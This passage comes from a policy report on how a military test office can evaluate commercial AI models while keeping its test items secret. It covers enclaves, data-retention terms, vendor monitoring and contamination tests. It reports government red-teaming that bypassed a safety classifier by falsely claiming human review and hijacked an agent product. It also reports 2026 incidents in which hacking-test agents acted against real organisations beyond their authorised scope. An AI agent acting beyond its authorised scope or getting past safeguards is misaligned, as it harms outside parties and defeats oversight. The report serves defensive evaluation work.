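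Trask and colleagues list clusters of many processors as their next step. The hardware is becoming available. Google Cloud describes an enclave-based service for Apple that combines Intel processors with NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips, which suggests that hosts can offer enclaves on current hardware at some scale. A vendor would still have to adapt its inference code for its largest model, and Google chose not to fully adapt its code even for one of its smallest.

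Agent tests raise a different difficulty because an agent needs tools. The army could put its route calculator and a copy of its database inside the enclave if both sides approved the code. A hacking test is harder because it needs target computers for the model to attack, and the model writes and runs new programs during the test. Neither side can review those programs beforehand, so the enclave would need another sealed area inside it where they can run safely. The published pilots only involved sending prompts and collecting answers.

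If a tool has to stay outside the enclave, every call to it can carry data out. Limiting the amount of data protects the vendor's weights much better than it protects the evaluator's prompts. If each of the army's 200 hacking tasks could send out one megabyte, the total would be 200 megabytes, or 0.02% of the trillion-parameter model's weights. But the 600 planning prompts, at about four characters per token, come to only 1.2 megabytes, so the first two tasks could send out all of them. The evaluator would also need to control where the data goes, for instance by running the outside tools on its own machines and blocking every other connection.

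Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could also make dangerous tests safer, because if a model tried to alter its test software or sandbox, the measurement would no longer match and the machine would halt. This doesn't follow from the mechanism they describe, which measures software as it loads. A program that changed while running would keep its original measurement unless something measured it again. Their example of the administrator who logs in after attestation relies on this gap.

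For now, enclaves are suitable when the test is a fixed set of text questions, the model is fairly small, and the evaluator has engineers who can review code. An enclave may be worth using for only part of a test.

### American government projects

CAISI's agreement with OpenMined, released on March 27, 2026, could help bring enclave testing into government. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) lists national security as one reason data, models or benchmarks may have to stay confidential. The two organisations will use PySyft, and CAISI expects the work to inform voluntary standards and advice on measuring AI, including its effects on workers' productivity.

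The research agreement is between a government institute and a software maker, so it doesn't oblige any vendor to load a model into an enclave. The announcement doesn't name a model or a planned test. An American test office could still ask CAISI, now called CAISSI, for its code reviews and any measurements it has verified. That would spare the office much of the work that slowed the pilots.

Another part of NIST has taken a simpler approach, acting as a trusted third party. Its Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE) offers a "sequestered" testbed, which keeps the test data away from the people who build the models. Under a road map dated July 24 (NIST, 2026), outside organisations contribute unpublished datasets with a task, vendors volunteer models, and NIST runs the tests. The evaluation period began in August.

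This protects test items from the vendor without special chips, provided that everyone trusts NIST and the model runs on NIST's machines. Under the road map, vendors "submit" their models, which may not always mean handing over the weights. If NIST queried a closed model through the vendor's API, the questions would reach the vendor. A test office that wants to contribute data should ask whether vendors always have to hand over the weights.

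AITE isn't ready for the army's planning test. It started with three tests and results from one model. According to NIST, the first tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety. Once finished, the programme is meant to be secure enough for controlled unclassified information, the US government's category for sensitive material that isn't classified. NIST also plans to publish each eligible model's name and score alongside the dataset and task. If an army submitted its ferry problems, the questions would stay private, but anyone could see their subject on the public leaderboard.

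## Deciding which queries the vendor may see

Enclaves can't yet handle most tests of large models or agents, so a vendor can read much of what an evaluator sends. The evaluator can still decide item by item what to send and by which route. Hiding everything would be a mistake, because a vendor that sees some of the traffic may detect use of a stolen key, reproduce and fix a fault, or notice that a test has gone wrong.

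### Repairs that followed government tests

The best evidence for sharing comes from the summer of 2025, when CAISI attacked ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf, and found two security flaws. Combined with a technique for hijacking the agent, the flaws let an attacker control the systems the agent could reach and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. CAISI reported the flaws immediately and OpenAI fixed them within one business day, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). OpenAI says CAISI at first thought the flaws were harmless, while CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* attributes that judgement to OpenAI's own engineers.

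AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. It attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked again. The two met about once a week. The testing produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product, others to change how it enforced its policies or to train its classifiers further.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a similar experience. Government testers found they could get past an early classifier by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the content, and Anthropic patched the weakness. Another attack disguised harmful exchanges so well that the company rebuilt the structure of its safeguards instead of blocking only that attack.

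These are the companies' own accounts, and both had reason to present the work as a success. But the repairs are specific, and OpenAI reports that AISI also thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger. In the cases the companies describe, the vendor acted on what the evaluator chose to report, and neither company credits a repair to reading the evaluator's logs. A test office could therefore get much of the same benefit by keeping its traffic private during the test and writing a good report afterwards.

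A delayed report works less well when the vendor and evaluator improve a safeguard together. OpenAI built special configurations in response to AISI's results, and Anthropic kept daily communication channels open at critical times. This cooperation also uses up test items, such as the AISI jailbreaks that OpenAI used to measure its improved monitoring. AISI says its work with vendors both informs governments about risks and helps developers strengthen their systems, but an army choosing between planning assistants mostly needs the information about risks.

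The vendor needs the exact prompt, system instructions, settings and model version to reproduce a fault. It has no copy of the request under zero data retention, so the evaluator has to keep one. Models answer differently from one run to the next, so the report should also include how often the fault occurred, such as "11 of 20 attempts".

### Stolen keys and other risks to the vendor

Vendors also worry about what evaluators, or people who steal from them, could do with their access. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, list seven risks:

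- theft of the model;
- reconstruction of the methods used to build it;
- tampering with it;
- bypassing its safeguards;
- accidental exposure of sensitive information;
- stolen credentials;
- access that stays open after the test has ended.

For an evaluator that can only send queries, bypassed safeguards are rated a high risk, and model theft, stolen credentials and lingering access are rated medium. The recommended controls include session logging and a review of query patterns, both of which require the vendor to see some of the evaluator's activity.

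Google funded the project, and the seven risks do not include a vendor learning too much about the evaluator. The paper considers only evaluation companies and independent researchers, and excludes government regulators and law enforcement. Its ratings may therefore not fit a military test office, which vets its staff more thoroughly than most companies but is a more attractive target for foreign spies.

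Stolen credentials are the best reason for a vendor to watch a government's account. The vendor receives every request made with a key, including those the evaluator never sent, but it can catch most thieves from metadata without reading the requests. Suppose the army registers two network addresses, its working hours and a limit of 2,000 requests a day. The vendor can suspend the key whenever a request falls outside those limits. A thief who stayed within them would still show up in a daily comparison of counts, for example if the vendor had received 640 requests and the army had logged 600. The key should also expire automatically on the last day of the test, as Hurel and colleagues recommend.

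A vendor can detect some misuse only by examining the text. For example, Anthropic worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration to develop a classifier that it runs on Claude traffic to detect nuclear misuse. An evaluator can't replace this monitoring because it can't see other customers' requests. But most of the benefit comes from monitoring ordinary customers, so the vendor would lose little by exempting a few known government accounts if it could be sure who was using them.

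### Who noticed the incidents of summer 2026

In July and August 2026, AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that AI agents in hacking tests had acted against real people or organisations outside the tests. The disclosures let readers compare what each party could see with what it noticed.

AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times across seven models. To measure the models' full ability, it allowed internet access and had the vendors' cyber classifiers switched off. In ten of those runs, beginning on July 25, agents took actions that AISI had not authorized. On the morning of July 28, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff started reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped every run within an hour. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) acknowledges that the evaluation itself was not monitored as it ran.

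OpenAI (2026) says AISI notified it on August 3, six days after the alert. One of the ten runs used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest used Anthropic's Mythos 5. OpenAI doesn't mention any alert of its own, although its servers had presumably processed every request in the GPT-5.6 Sol run. The cyber classifiers were off, so OpenAI may have had nothing in place to raise one. It also couldn't see the network traffic leaving AISI's machines, which had set off the original alert.

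On July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed an earlier incident, Anthropic began reviewing stored transcripts from 141,006 runs of its hacking tests. By the next day it had identified three incidents of its own, the earliest dating from April. They involved test environments from Irregular, a company that builds and runs security tests for AI vendors. A configuration mistake had given these environments an internet connection they should not have had. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither Anthropic nor Irregular had known about the mistake, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach hadn't noticed anything.

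Anthropic told Irregular about the problem on July 27. Two days later, Irregular told OpenAI about a similar incident involving OpenAI's models. The dates suggest that Anthropic's stored transcripts exposed a fault that had also affected OpenAI's tests. This is an argument for letting vendors keep test traffic, since Irregular had missed the fault.

But some of those transcripts had existed for about three months before anyone found the problem. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts after the fact. An evaluator can also store and search its own transcripts without giving the vendor a copy. After its incident, AISI scanned about 40,000 transcripts of past tests for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.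 Under zero data retention, the evaluator's archive may be the only one, so it needs a backup.

All three organisations then changed their practice or promised to. AISI is introducing live monitoring that can block an action, and it now requires a specific justification for internet access. Anthropic built a classifier for its own evaluations that stops an attempted escape before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. In September, Anthropic said a wider scan had found nothing as severe beyond the four incidents it knew of by then. OpenAI said it would review how it agrees on scope, monitoring, stop conditions and incident notices with outside testers, but its August announcement set no specific rules.

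Anthropic also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to monitor its own tests live. The monitor should know the scope of the test, follow the model's reasoning, actions and network activity, and end the run if the model goes outside that scope. Every prompt should also state which targets and actions are allowed. This is sensible, but the vendor receives that statement with each request, so an army should give its test networks names that reveal nothing.

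| Problem | What the vendor can see | What the evaluator can see | Who is better placed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief uses the key | Every request made with it | Its own requests and the vendor's count | Vendor, mostly from metadata |
| An agent goes beyond the test | The model's text and returned tool results | The same, plus network traffic and the intended scope | Evaluator |
| A test item is faulty | Odd answers | Answers, scores and the scoring rule | Evaluator |
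| An attacker uses many accounts | Patterns across customers | Nothing | Vendor |
| The server runs the wrong model version | Server settings | Unexpected changes in the answers | Vendor |

For most government tests, the vendor should monitor the account while the evaluator monitors the content. If the evaluator uses a language model for this, it should run an open-weight model on its own machines, because using one through an API would send the whole transcript to another vendor. A test office without enough staff to respond to alerts shouldn't run agents with internet access. The evaluator should also promise to tell the vendor about any incident within a day or so, and prepare a report form that leaves out the test items.

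### Grading the items

The test office can now sort its items by grading each one for sensitivity, meaning what a stranger could learn from it, and for reuse value, meaning what the office would lose if it could never trust the item again.

The two grades often differ. A difficult scheduling puzzle about a bakery is barely sensitive, but it may have taken a week to write and could be useful for years. A question about next May's exercise is very sensitive but will be useless by June. A contract or a held-out set can give the puzzle the protection it needs from training and tuning. The vendor shouldn't be able to read the exercise question at all, so it belongs in an enclave or on the army's own machines.

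Someone other than a query's author should grade it, because the author already knows the context and may not notice how much a phrase gives away. A reviewer should then read everything going to the same vendor as one document, because items that are harmless on their own can be revealing together.

### Substitute tasks

A substitute task tests the same skill without the military details. The army could turn a ferry crossing into a problem about lorries stranded by a collapsed bridge. If the original has 60-tonne vehicles and a ferry that carries 120 tonnes, the writer can halve both figures so that the task no longer contains the weight of a battle tank. Two vehicles still fit on each crossing. With a 20-minute round trip and eight hours of darkness, the ferry makes 24 trips and carries 48 vehicles in either version, so the scoring rule can stay the same.

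Disguising a query takes more than changing its nouns. A civilian ferry company has no reason to cross only at night or to keep its lorries 100 metres apart, so the writer has to find an ordinary reason for each constraint or drop it. For example, a tidal window could replace the hours of darkness. The office can also mix in decoys, such as railway and hospital scheduling problems, so that river crossings no longer stand out. It can draft the decoys with little effort by using a language model on its own machines.

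The office needs to check that a substitute measures the same thing as its original. It can do this without disclosing anything by giving both versions to an open-weight model that it runs itself. Suppose the model solves 58 of 100 originals and 61 of their substitutes, and in 15 pairs it solves only one version. Chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 1.96 × √15, or 7.6 items, so a gap of 3 gives no reason to think the substitutes are easier.

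That check covers planning skill in one model. It can't show whether a closed model knows the army's manuals, understands its abbreviations or refuses to discuss minefields, because the substitutes leave those things out. The office still needs some realistic items to test those things, and should send them by a more protected route.

### Sending, retiring and reporting

The office should try each item on the open-weight model before sending it to a vendor. A typing error or a broken scoring rule does no harm at that stage. If the office discovers the problem after sending the item, it has exposed the item to the vendor without learning anything from it.

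Each sensitive item should then go to a vendor only once. If the army is comparing two models from the same vendor, it can send the item to both in the same week and count this as one exposure. Repeating an item shows how much the answers vary, but the office can measure that with less valuable items. Many testing programs automatically resend a request after a timeout, even though the first request may have reached the vendor. The office should turn off automatic retries for sensitive items and count a failed request as an exposure.

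A ledger should record which vendor and host received each test item, when, and under what terms. An item that Anthropic has received is still new to OpenAI, so the army can keep using it to test OpenAI's models. If the item reached Anthropic's model through Google, the ledger should mark it as exposed to Google too.

Once the office has sent an item to the vendor, it retires that item from the set that supports purchase decisions. The office can still use retired items to check that an old fault hasn't returned, to train new staff, and to give the vendor examples.

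The office should normally wait until scoring is complete before reporting a weakness to the vendor, and should describe it in general terms. An engineer can start work from "The model ignores capacity limits that appear in footnotes," which doesn't reveal that the test involved ferries. The office can attach a few retired test items and keep the scoring rules private. But it should immediately report any flaw that puts current users at risk, as CAISI did with the ChatGPT Agent attack, because protecting a test item doesn't justify leaving users exposed for a month.

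### The ARC-AGI precedent

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, already divides its tests in a similar way. It has a public set of ARC-AGI puzzles that anyone can use, a semi-private set that it sends to vendors' APIs to produce official scores, and a private set that only a few trusted parties can see. ARC-AGI-2, the second version, has 120 semi-private and 120 private tasks, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

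ARC Prize requires a zero-data-retention agreement from every vendor it tests, but still assumes the semi-private set may leak a little over time. It limits how many models it tests, keeps web search off so tasks don't reach the web, and releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year. It also tracks the gap between scores on public and semi-private tasks, since a narrowing gap can mean the semi-private tasks have become too familiar.

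The gap between the two scores is an imperfect warning sign. It also closes when a model can solve nearly everything, and it may not change if a vendor trains its model on similar puzzles, because both scores would rise together.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that in June 2026 the foundation declined to run its verified evaluation on Claude Fable 5 because of Anthropic's new retention rule. ARC Prize's *Results* now lists scores for that model on the first two versions of ARC-AGI. The foundation still requires zero data retention, so Anthropic probably granted it an exemption. An army with a contract to offer should have at least as much bargaining power as the foundation.

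A test can become too easy within two months even when its items are protected, as ARC-AGI-3 shows. The best listed score rose from 7.78%, for a model dated July 9, 2026, to 99.95%, for one dated September 2, 55 days later. In between, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16%. The Decoder noted that Anthropic had not explained that model's gain, and considered targeted data and training plausible causes. The foundation also reports some ARC-AGI-3 results with vendors' own software for managing long tasks, which may account for part of the rise. None of these explanations requires a leak, because the puzzle format is public and vendors can practise on it without seeing any private tasks. The army should therefore keep the format of its held-out items private too, and expect to need harder ones before a year has passed.

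### Using an ordinary account

An evaluator could also buy access as an ordinary customer without saying that it works for a government. A contractor with a company credit card could set this up in an afternoon. The vendor couldn't then give the test special treatment, and the evaluator would be testing the product that the public gets.

If a government tests through an account that the vendor doesn't know is the government's, the vendor's default retention rules apply instead of the negotiated terms. Ordinary accounts also don't get models with their safeguards removed, and some models are available only to customers whose identity the vendor has checked. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, for example, offers more permissive models to vetted security researchers.

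Safety tests would probably not last long on such an account. When AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI switched off the system that bans accounts. By the end of that work, developing an attack that beat all the safeguards triggered so many warnings that OpenAI would expect to eventually ban an ordinary user who tried it. A ban would end the test, and an investigation of the account might reveal who was running it.

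Whether a government can legally hide its identity from the vendor depends on the country and the vendor's terms. Those terms commonly require accurate registration details and forbid attempts to get around safeguards, so registering under a false company name could itself breach the contract. Officials may also need specific authority to conceal who they are when buying. A contractor that registers truthfully under its own name runs less legal risk, but if it is already known for defence work, its name reveals the government's involvement. Whatever name is used, the content and timing of the queries and the payment details may identify the customer.

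Getting permission in advance is better. The main contract can allow the test office to open a few ordinary accounts without telling the vendor which ones, and can protect the office from claims that it broke the standard terms. The office then sends about a hundred disposable prompts through both routes and compares the answers. It shouldn't send sensitive items through the ordinary accounts, because they have the weakest protection of any route.

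### A programme of 1,200 items

Suppose the army starts a new programme with 1,200 unused items: 960 planning items, 200 hacking tasks and 40 questions about radio jamming. It divides them as follows.

| Items | Number | Route | After use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning tasks in civilian form | 480 | Shared API with zero data retention | Assume exposed; use to check for old faults |
| Hacking tasks and jamming questions | 240 | API under negotiated evaluator terms | Retire; release some for repair |
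| Planning tasks with real loads and doctrine | 120 | Secure enclave | Reuse if the enclave's checks all passed |
| Reserve of planning tasks in civilian form | 360 | None until opened, then evaluator terms | Retire after one round |

The hacking and jamming items get the negotiated terms because safety classifiers are most likely to flag them. The 120 realistic planning tasks are too sensitive for a vendor to read. If the vendor won't load its model into an enclave, the army should keep those tasks on its own machines and do without that part of the score. Otherwise, any failed negotiation would put the most sensitive items on the least protected route.

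In the first year, all 480 civilian planning tasks are new to the vendor, so the army does not need to use the reserve. From the second year, the army needs fresh items. For these, the share of leaked items in the earlier inflation formula is zero.

The number of rounds depends on how many items the army opens each time. With k items and a true score of 60%, the measured score falls within about 1.96 × √(0.24/k) of the true score in 95% of tests.

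| Items opened per round | Rounds from 360 items | Margin on a 60% score |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6 | ±12.4 points |
| 90 | 4 | ±10.1 points |
| 120 | 3 | ±8.8 points |
| 180 | 2 | ±7.2 points |

The army chooses 120, so the reserve covers the second, third and fourth years. It should divide the reserve into three sealed batches at the start, assigning items at random and using the open-weight model to check that the batches are about equally hard. Year-to-year comparisons will still be rough, because the difference between two batches of 120 has a margin of error of about 12.4 points. A rise from 60% to 68% could be luck. If the army only wants to know whether a model clears 55%, a score of 70% on one batch is easily enough to show that it does.

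The army can extend the programme by writing new items. If it starts with R items, opens k a year and adds w between rounds, with w smaller than k, the reserve lasts (R − w)/(k − w) rounds, rounded down. Adding 60 items a year gives (360 − 60)/(120 − 60), or five rounds instead of three. At the earlier estimate of $400 per item, that costs $24,000 a year. The army could replace all 120 items for $48,000 a year and never run out.

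These figures assume one round a year, with every competing vendor tested on the same batch at about the same time. Vendors release models much more often than that. ARC Prize lists Claude Fable 5 under June 9, Fable 5.1 under September 1 and Fable 5.2 under November 9, 2026. If the army opened a new batch for each release, a reserve meant to last three years would run out in five months. The army could instead use the 480 exposed tasks as a rough screen for every new model, and open a sealed batch only when it has to decide on a purchase.

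## Checking whether the vendor kept its promises

Fresh test items protect the army's next score even if the vendor misused the old ones, but they don't show whether it did. The test office needs to find that out before it claims the agreed payment, reuses old items or signs a larger contract.

The vendor has usually promised not to store the queries, let its staff read them, train on them, or tune its models or filters against the test. It has also promised, at least implicitly, to serve the model named on the bill.

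A breach is much easier to prove than compliance. Finding one of the army's prompts in a vendor database would prove that the vendor had stored it, but if a search of the database finds none, the prompts could still be in a backup, a crash report or a subcontractor's system. Similarly, a statistical test that finds no sign of a breach may have been too weak to detect one.

### What a SOC 2 report covers

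A vendor that has to show how it protects data will often send a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accounting firm gives its opinion on the vendor's controls, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the vendor can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers how well they worked over a period, often six to twelve months.

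A Type 2 report that includes confidentiality is useful to a test office because it may show that the vendor limits who can log in to its servers, reviews those permissions and deletes customer data on schedule. But the vendor's management writes the description of the system, and the auditors usually test each control on a sample. Suppose ZDR has failed on 40 of the 2,000 accounts that should have it. An auditor who checks 25 accounts at random has about a 60% chance (0.98²⁵) of missing every failure, and only a 1.25% chance of checking the army's account.

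The vendor's SOC 2 report may exclude the cloud company that hosts the service, so the army may need that company's report too. If the reporting period ended in September, the report doesn't cover anything the army sent in December. A SOC 2 report doesn't normally trace what went into a model's training data, and it can't show whether an engineer wrote new practice problems after hearing about the army's ferries. The test office should read the list of services covered and the exceptions the auditors found before the overall opinion.

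### Access logs and who controls them

An access log can prove that somebody read a prompt. For conversations kept under its 30-day rule, Anthropic says it records all staff access in a "tamper-proof log" that reviewers cannot suppress or modify. Eligible organisations can also add their own encryption keys and receive access transparency logs.

A log entry showing that a reviewer opened a ferry prompt would be good evidence that the reviewer read it. The lack of an entry would be weaker evidence that nobody did. Anthropic's assurance covers what reviewers can do to the log, but not who administers it. The log might also omit an engineer who copied text from a server's memory, or a colleague who looked over a reviewer's shoulder.

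Customer-managed keys give the army a second record of when its data was decrypted, kept by a key service that the vendor might not run. If that record shows a decryption at 03:12 and the vendor's log has no matching entry, the army can ask the vendor to explain it. But the key service records only that some system decrypted the data. The vendor's automated classifiers may also need the key, so most entries will not involve a person reading the data.

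The army can at least check that the logs work. It can ask the vendor to have an approved reviewer open one disposable prompt, then look for that access in both records. It could also plant bait, such as a prompt containing a web address that appears nowhere else. The army would have to keep the model's own web tools off. A visit to the page would then show that someone or something had followed the link, though it might only be a security scanner, and the army would learn almost nothing if nobody visited.

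### Inspecting the logging settings on site

If the contract includes audit rights, an inspector can test the settings on the live system. The inspector could proceed as follows.

1. Send a prompt containing a random phrase from the army's ZDR account, and another phrase from an ordinary account with 30-day retention.
2. Watch the vendor's engineers search the logs, databases, crash reports and backups for both phrases.
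3. Check that the search finds the ordinary account's phrase and not the army's.
4. Read the change history of the army's retention setting back to the first day of the test.

The ordinary account matters because a search that finds neither phrase may be faulty. Unless the vendor has edited it, the change history shows whether someone turned retention on during the test and off again before the visit.

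This is the best evidence an outsider can get about storage, but it covers only the systems that the engineers agree to search, and a setting can change the next day. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings state the conditions under which they hold, and that the findings expire when those conditions change. They also suggest automated monitoring for configuration changes. They propose showing especially sensitive material on site to only part of the audit team, under a strict nondisclosure agreement. A vendor might accept that more readily than an open-ended military inspection.

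Brundage and colleagues divide audits into four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them. They can rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. An army that sends two inspectors for a day should expect to catch mistakes, but not a vendor determined to hide something.

### Whether the model prefers the original order

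Training on the test items can leave traces in the model, which the army can look for without entering the vendor's building. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) presents a test based on the order of the items.

Suppose the army shuffles its 600 prompts once and saves them in that order as one file. A model that has never seen the file has no reason to prefer this order to any other. A model trained on the file may have learned which prompt follows which. The auditor joins the prompts into one long text, measures how probable the model finds it, and repeats the measurement with the prompts in many random orders. If b of m shuffled versions are more probable than the original, then

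p = (b + 1)/(m + 1).

If none of 99 shuffles scores higher than the original order, p is 0.01. A model that had never seen the file would produce a result this extreme only 1% of the time. The auditor can rely on this figure without knowing anything about the training data, as long as the original order was random. Oren and colleagues also use a faster version that cuts the file into about 50 pieces, compares each piece with its own shuffles, and tests whether the original order scores higher on average.

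To test the method's sensitivity, Oren and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on about 20 billion tokens of text that included ten planted test sets. The faster version of the method detected all seven sets that appeared ten or more times but missed all three that appeared once. In a second experiment, the detection threshold was around four copies. In slides for a conference talk, they report a detection rate of about half for two to four copies.

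The order test is better at detecting training on a leaked file than on a leaked API log. A log normally holds each prompt as a separate record among other customers' traffic, and training software usually shuffles its data, so a model could learn every prompt without learning their order. A batch job keeps all 600 prompts together, so a model trained on it is more likely to learn their order. The test also checks only for exact copies.

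The order test requires the probability of text that the auditor supplies, but commercial APIs that return probabilities generally return them only for text the model writes. When Cai and colleagues compared services in March 2025, OpenAI returned probabilities for the 20 most likely candidates for each output token, while Anthropic and Amazon Bedrock returned none. The army can therefore run the order test on an open-weight model on its own machines, but not through the API of a leading closed model.

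### Whether examples help or confuse the model

*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer test that doesn't depend on order. The auditor measures the probability the model assigns to one item, then places another item from the same set before it and measures again. If the set is unfamiliar to the model, the added item usually raises the probability by showing the format and style. If the model has memorised the set, the added item helps little and can disrupt recall, so the probability often falls. The contamination score is the share of items for which the probability falls.

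On models with known training data, this score almost perfectly separated datasets the models had trained on from unseen ones. About 100 items are enough for a stable result. Zawalski and colleagues treat scores above 80% as a red flag. Most unseen datasets score below 20%, but some reach 60%, so they recommend comparing several models on the same dataset.

The method also responds to altered copies. Fine-tuning a model on fragments of MMLU questions sharply raised its score on the original questions. That makes the test harder to evade, but a high score doesn't prove the vendor used the army's prompts, because training on someone else's very similar planning problems could have the same effect.

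This test also needs token probabilities. Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) tried to do without them in *Uncovering the Tells*. In their version, the auditor asks the model only for the next token, with and without examples placed before the text, and records whether the answer matches the real text. The examples change the answer at only about 10% of positions, so the auditor checks 16 promising positions per item. For 100 items, that takes up to 100 × 16 × 2 = 3,200 requests.

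On 11 open models, this worked nearly as well as the method that uses probabilities, but it failed on the commercial models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly replied as an assistant would instead of continuing the text, and gave the right token at about 1% of positions. Results for Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models did not clearly differ between text they had probably seen and text from 2026. The method also requires an API that lets the customer write the beginning of the model's answer, and some vendors have withdrawn this feature from newer models.

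Running any such test through an API sends the items to the vendor again, in hundreds of overlapping pieces, so a test office should use only retired items.

### How large a leak a test can miss

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give a rough formula for what a contamination test could have found. Let m be the number of items tested, and let e be the average difference between the detector's scores for seen and unseen items, measured in standard deviations. With a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection, the smallest share of leaked items that the test can reliably find is about

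2.486/(e√m).

If e is 0.5 and the army tests 400 items, the result is 0.25, so at least 100 of the 400 items would have to be in the training data. If e is only 0.1, the result is 1.24, which means more than all 400 items would have to be in the training data, so a finding of "no evidence" would be worthless.

The formula is only a first approximation. When Shihab and colleagues used it to choose sample sizes, the small samples it recommended failed in all nine cases they checked. To estimate e, an auditor also needs items the model was certainly trained on and comparable items it certainly wasn't, which are hard to find for a closed model. In Shihab and colleagues' experiments, exact copies were easier to detect than paraphrases. They also cite a study of 25 models by Zarzecki and colleagues, in which only 201 of 335 contamination audits reached the right answer.

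### Comparing 400 exposed items with 400 fresh ones

The army can make a simpler comparison through any API, using only scores. It gives the vendor's new model 400 items that it sent to the vendor last year and 400 fresh ones. If the old items leaked, the model should do better on them.

Suppose the model scores about 60%. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is

√(2 × 0.6 × 0.4/400) ≈ 0.035, or 3.5 points.

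At the usual 5% significance level, an observed gap is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors, or 6.8 points. But if the true gap were exactly 6.8 points, the observed gap would be smaller than that half the time. For the army to have an 80% chance of getting a significant result, the true gap must be about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors, or 9.7 points.

| True gap between old and fresh items | Chance that the comparison finds it |
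|---|---|
| 3 points | 14% |
| 5 points | 30% |
| 7 points | 52% |
| 10 points | 82% |
| 15 points | 99% |

If the model scores 95% on leaked items, as in the earlier example, a gap of 9.7 points means that about 111 of the 400 old items leaked. A smaller leak would often go unnoticed. Leaking could also raise scores by less than in that example. The ZebraLogic puzzles suggested a gain of about 9 points on leaked items, which this comparison could miss even if all 400 had leaked.

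In the programme of 1,200 items, the army would have 480 exposed civilian tasks and a fresh batch of 120, so it could reliably find only gaps of 14 points or more. To find a 5-point gap reliably, it would need about 1,500 items in each group, and the fresh ones would cost $600,000 at $400 each.

The two groups also have to be equally difficult. If the fresh items are 8 points harder, an honest vendor will look as if it had cheated, while fresh items that are 8 points easier could hide a real leak. The best protection is to assign items to the two groups at random before sending any, as with the sealed batches. If the old items have already been sent, testers can use an open-weight model to estimate the difference in difficulty. If that model scores 58% on the old items and 53% on the fresh ones, about 5 points of any gap in the vendor's model probably come from difficulty, although the margin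 of error on this estimate is nearly 7 points.

Even a large gap between well-matched groups doesn't show how the leak happened. A contractor might have put the old items on a public website, where the vendor's software collected them.

### Planting 20 canaries

A canary can connect a leak to particular prompts. Suppose one of the army's planning problems mentions an invented ferry, the *Marlow*, with maintenance code 417. The army drew the code at random from 1,000 possibilities and has used it nowhere else. It plants 20 such facts and keeps the list offline. A year later it asks the vendor's new model for the *Marlow*'s maintenance code and the other 19 facts, accepting one answer to each question.

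A model that never saw the prompts has a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing each code. It doesn't matter if the model has favourite numbers, because the army chose the codes at random. The chance of at least one false match is

1 − 0.999²⁰ ≈ 0.02, or 2%.

The chance of two or more matches is about 1 in 5,000. One match is a good reason to question the vendor, and two would be strong evidence that the prompts, or text derived from them, reached the training data.

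These figures hold only if the army fixes the rules in advance. With ten guesses for each code, the chance of a false match rises to 18%. If the army asks five new models the questions once each, the chance of at least one false match is about 10%. The army should also plant different codes for each vendor and route, so that a match shows which copy leaked.

*DyePack* applies the same idea to public test sets by planting questions with randomly chosen target answers. A model trained on the set tends to give those answers, so the auditor can detect the training without token probabilities and calculate the false-alarm rate exactly. In an API test, the vendor receives the army's questions but often not its answer key, so the code has to appear in the prompt.

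The risk of missing a leak is much harder to calculate. A model trained on a fact only once may never be able to repeat it, as the order test's failure on single copies suggests. The army should therefore mention each invented fact in at least ten prompts, worded differently so that deduplication software doesn't delete most of them. If each of the 20 codes then had a 10% chance of resurfacing after the vendor trained on the log, the army would catch at least one about 88% of the time. If the chance were 2%, that would fall to about 33%. For a closed model, the army doesn't know which figure is closer to the truth.

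These canaries have a different purpose from the published strings that Anthropic's filters look for. A published string marks a document as one that an honest vendor should leave out of training. The army's codes should look like ordinary detail, because a vendor that recognised them could delete those lines and train on the rest.

### What a clean result leaves open

Even if the gap between old and fresh items is one point and no code resurfaces, the vendor could still have all 600 prompts in an archive, because storing them doesn't affect the model. An analyst could have read every one and told the sales team that an army was about to buy.

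The vendor could also have trained on paraphrases. An engineer who turns the ferry problems into new exercises would change the names and numbers, which would remove the *Marlow* and its code. The score gap could vanish too, because practice on similar problems also raises scores on fresh items. Detectors that examine the text don't solve this. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* notes that small changes in wording can alter their results.

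A clean result also applies to only one version of the model. If the vendor still has the prompts, it could train the next version on them.

### Whether the API serves the promised model

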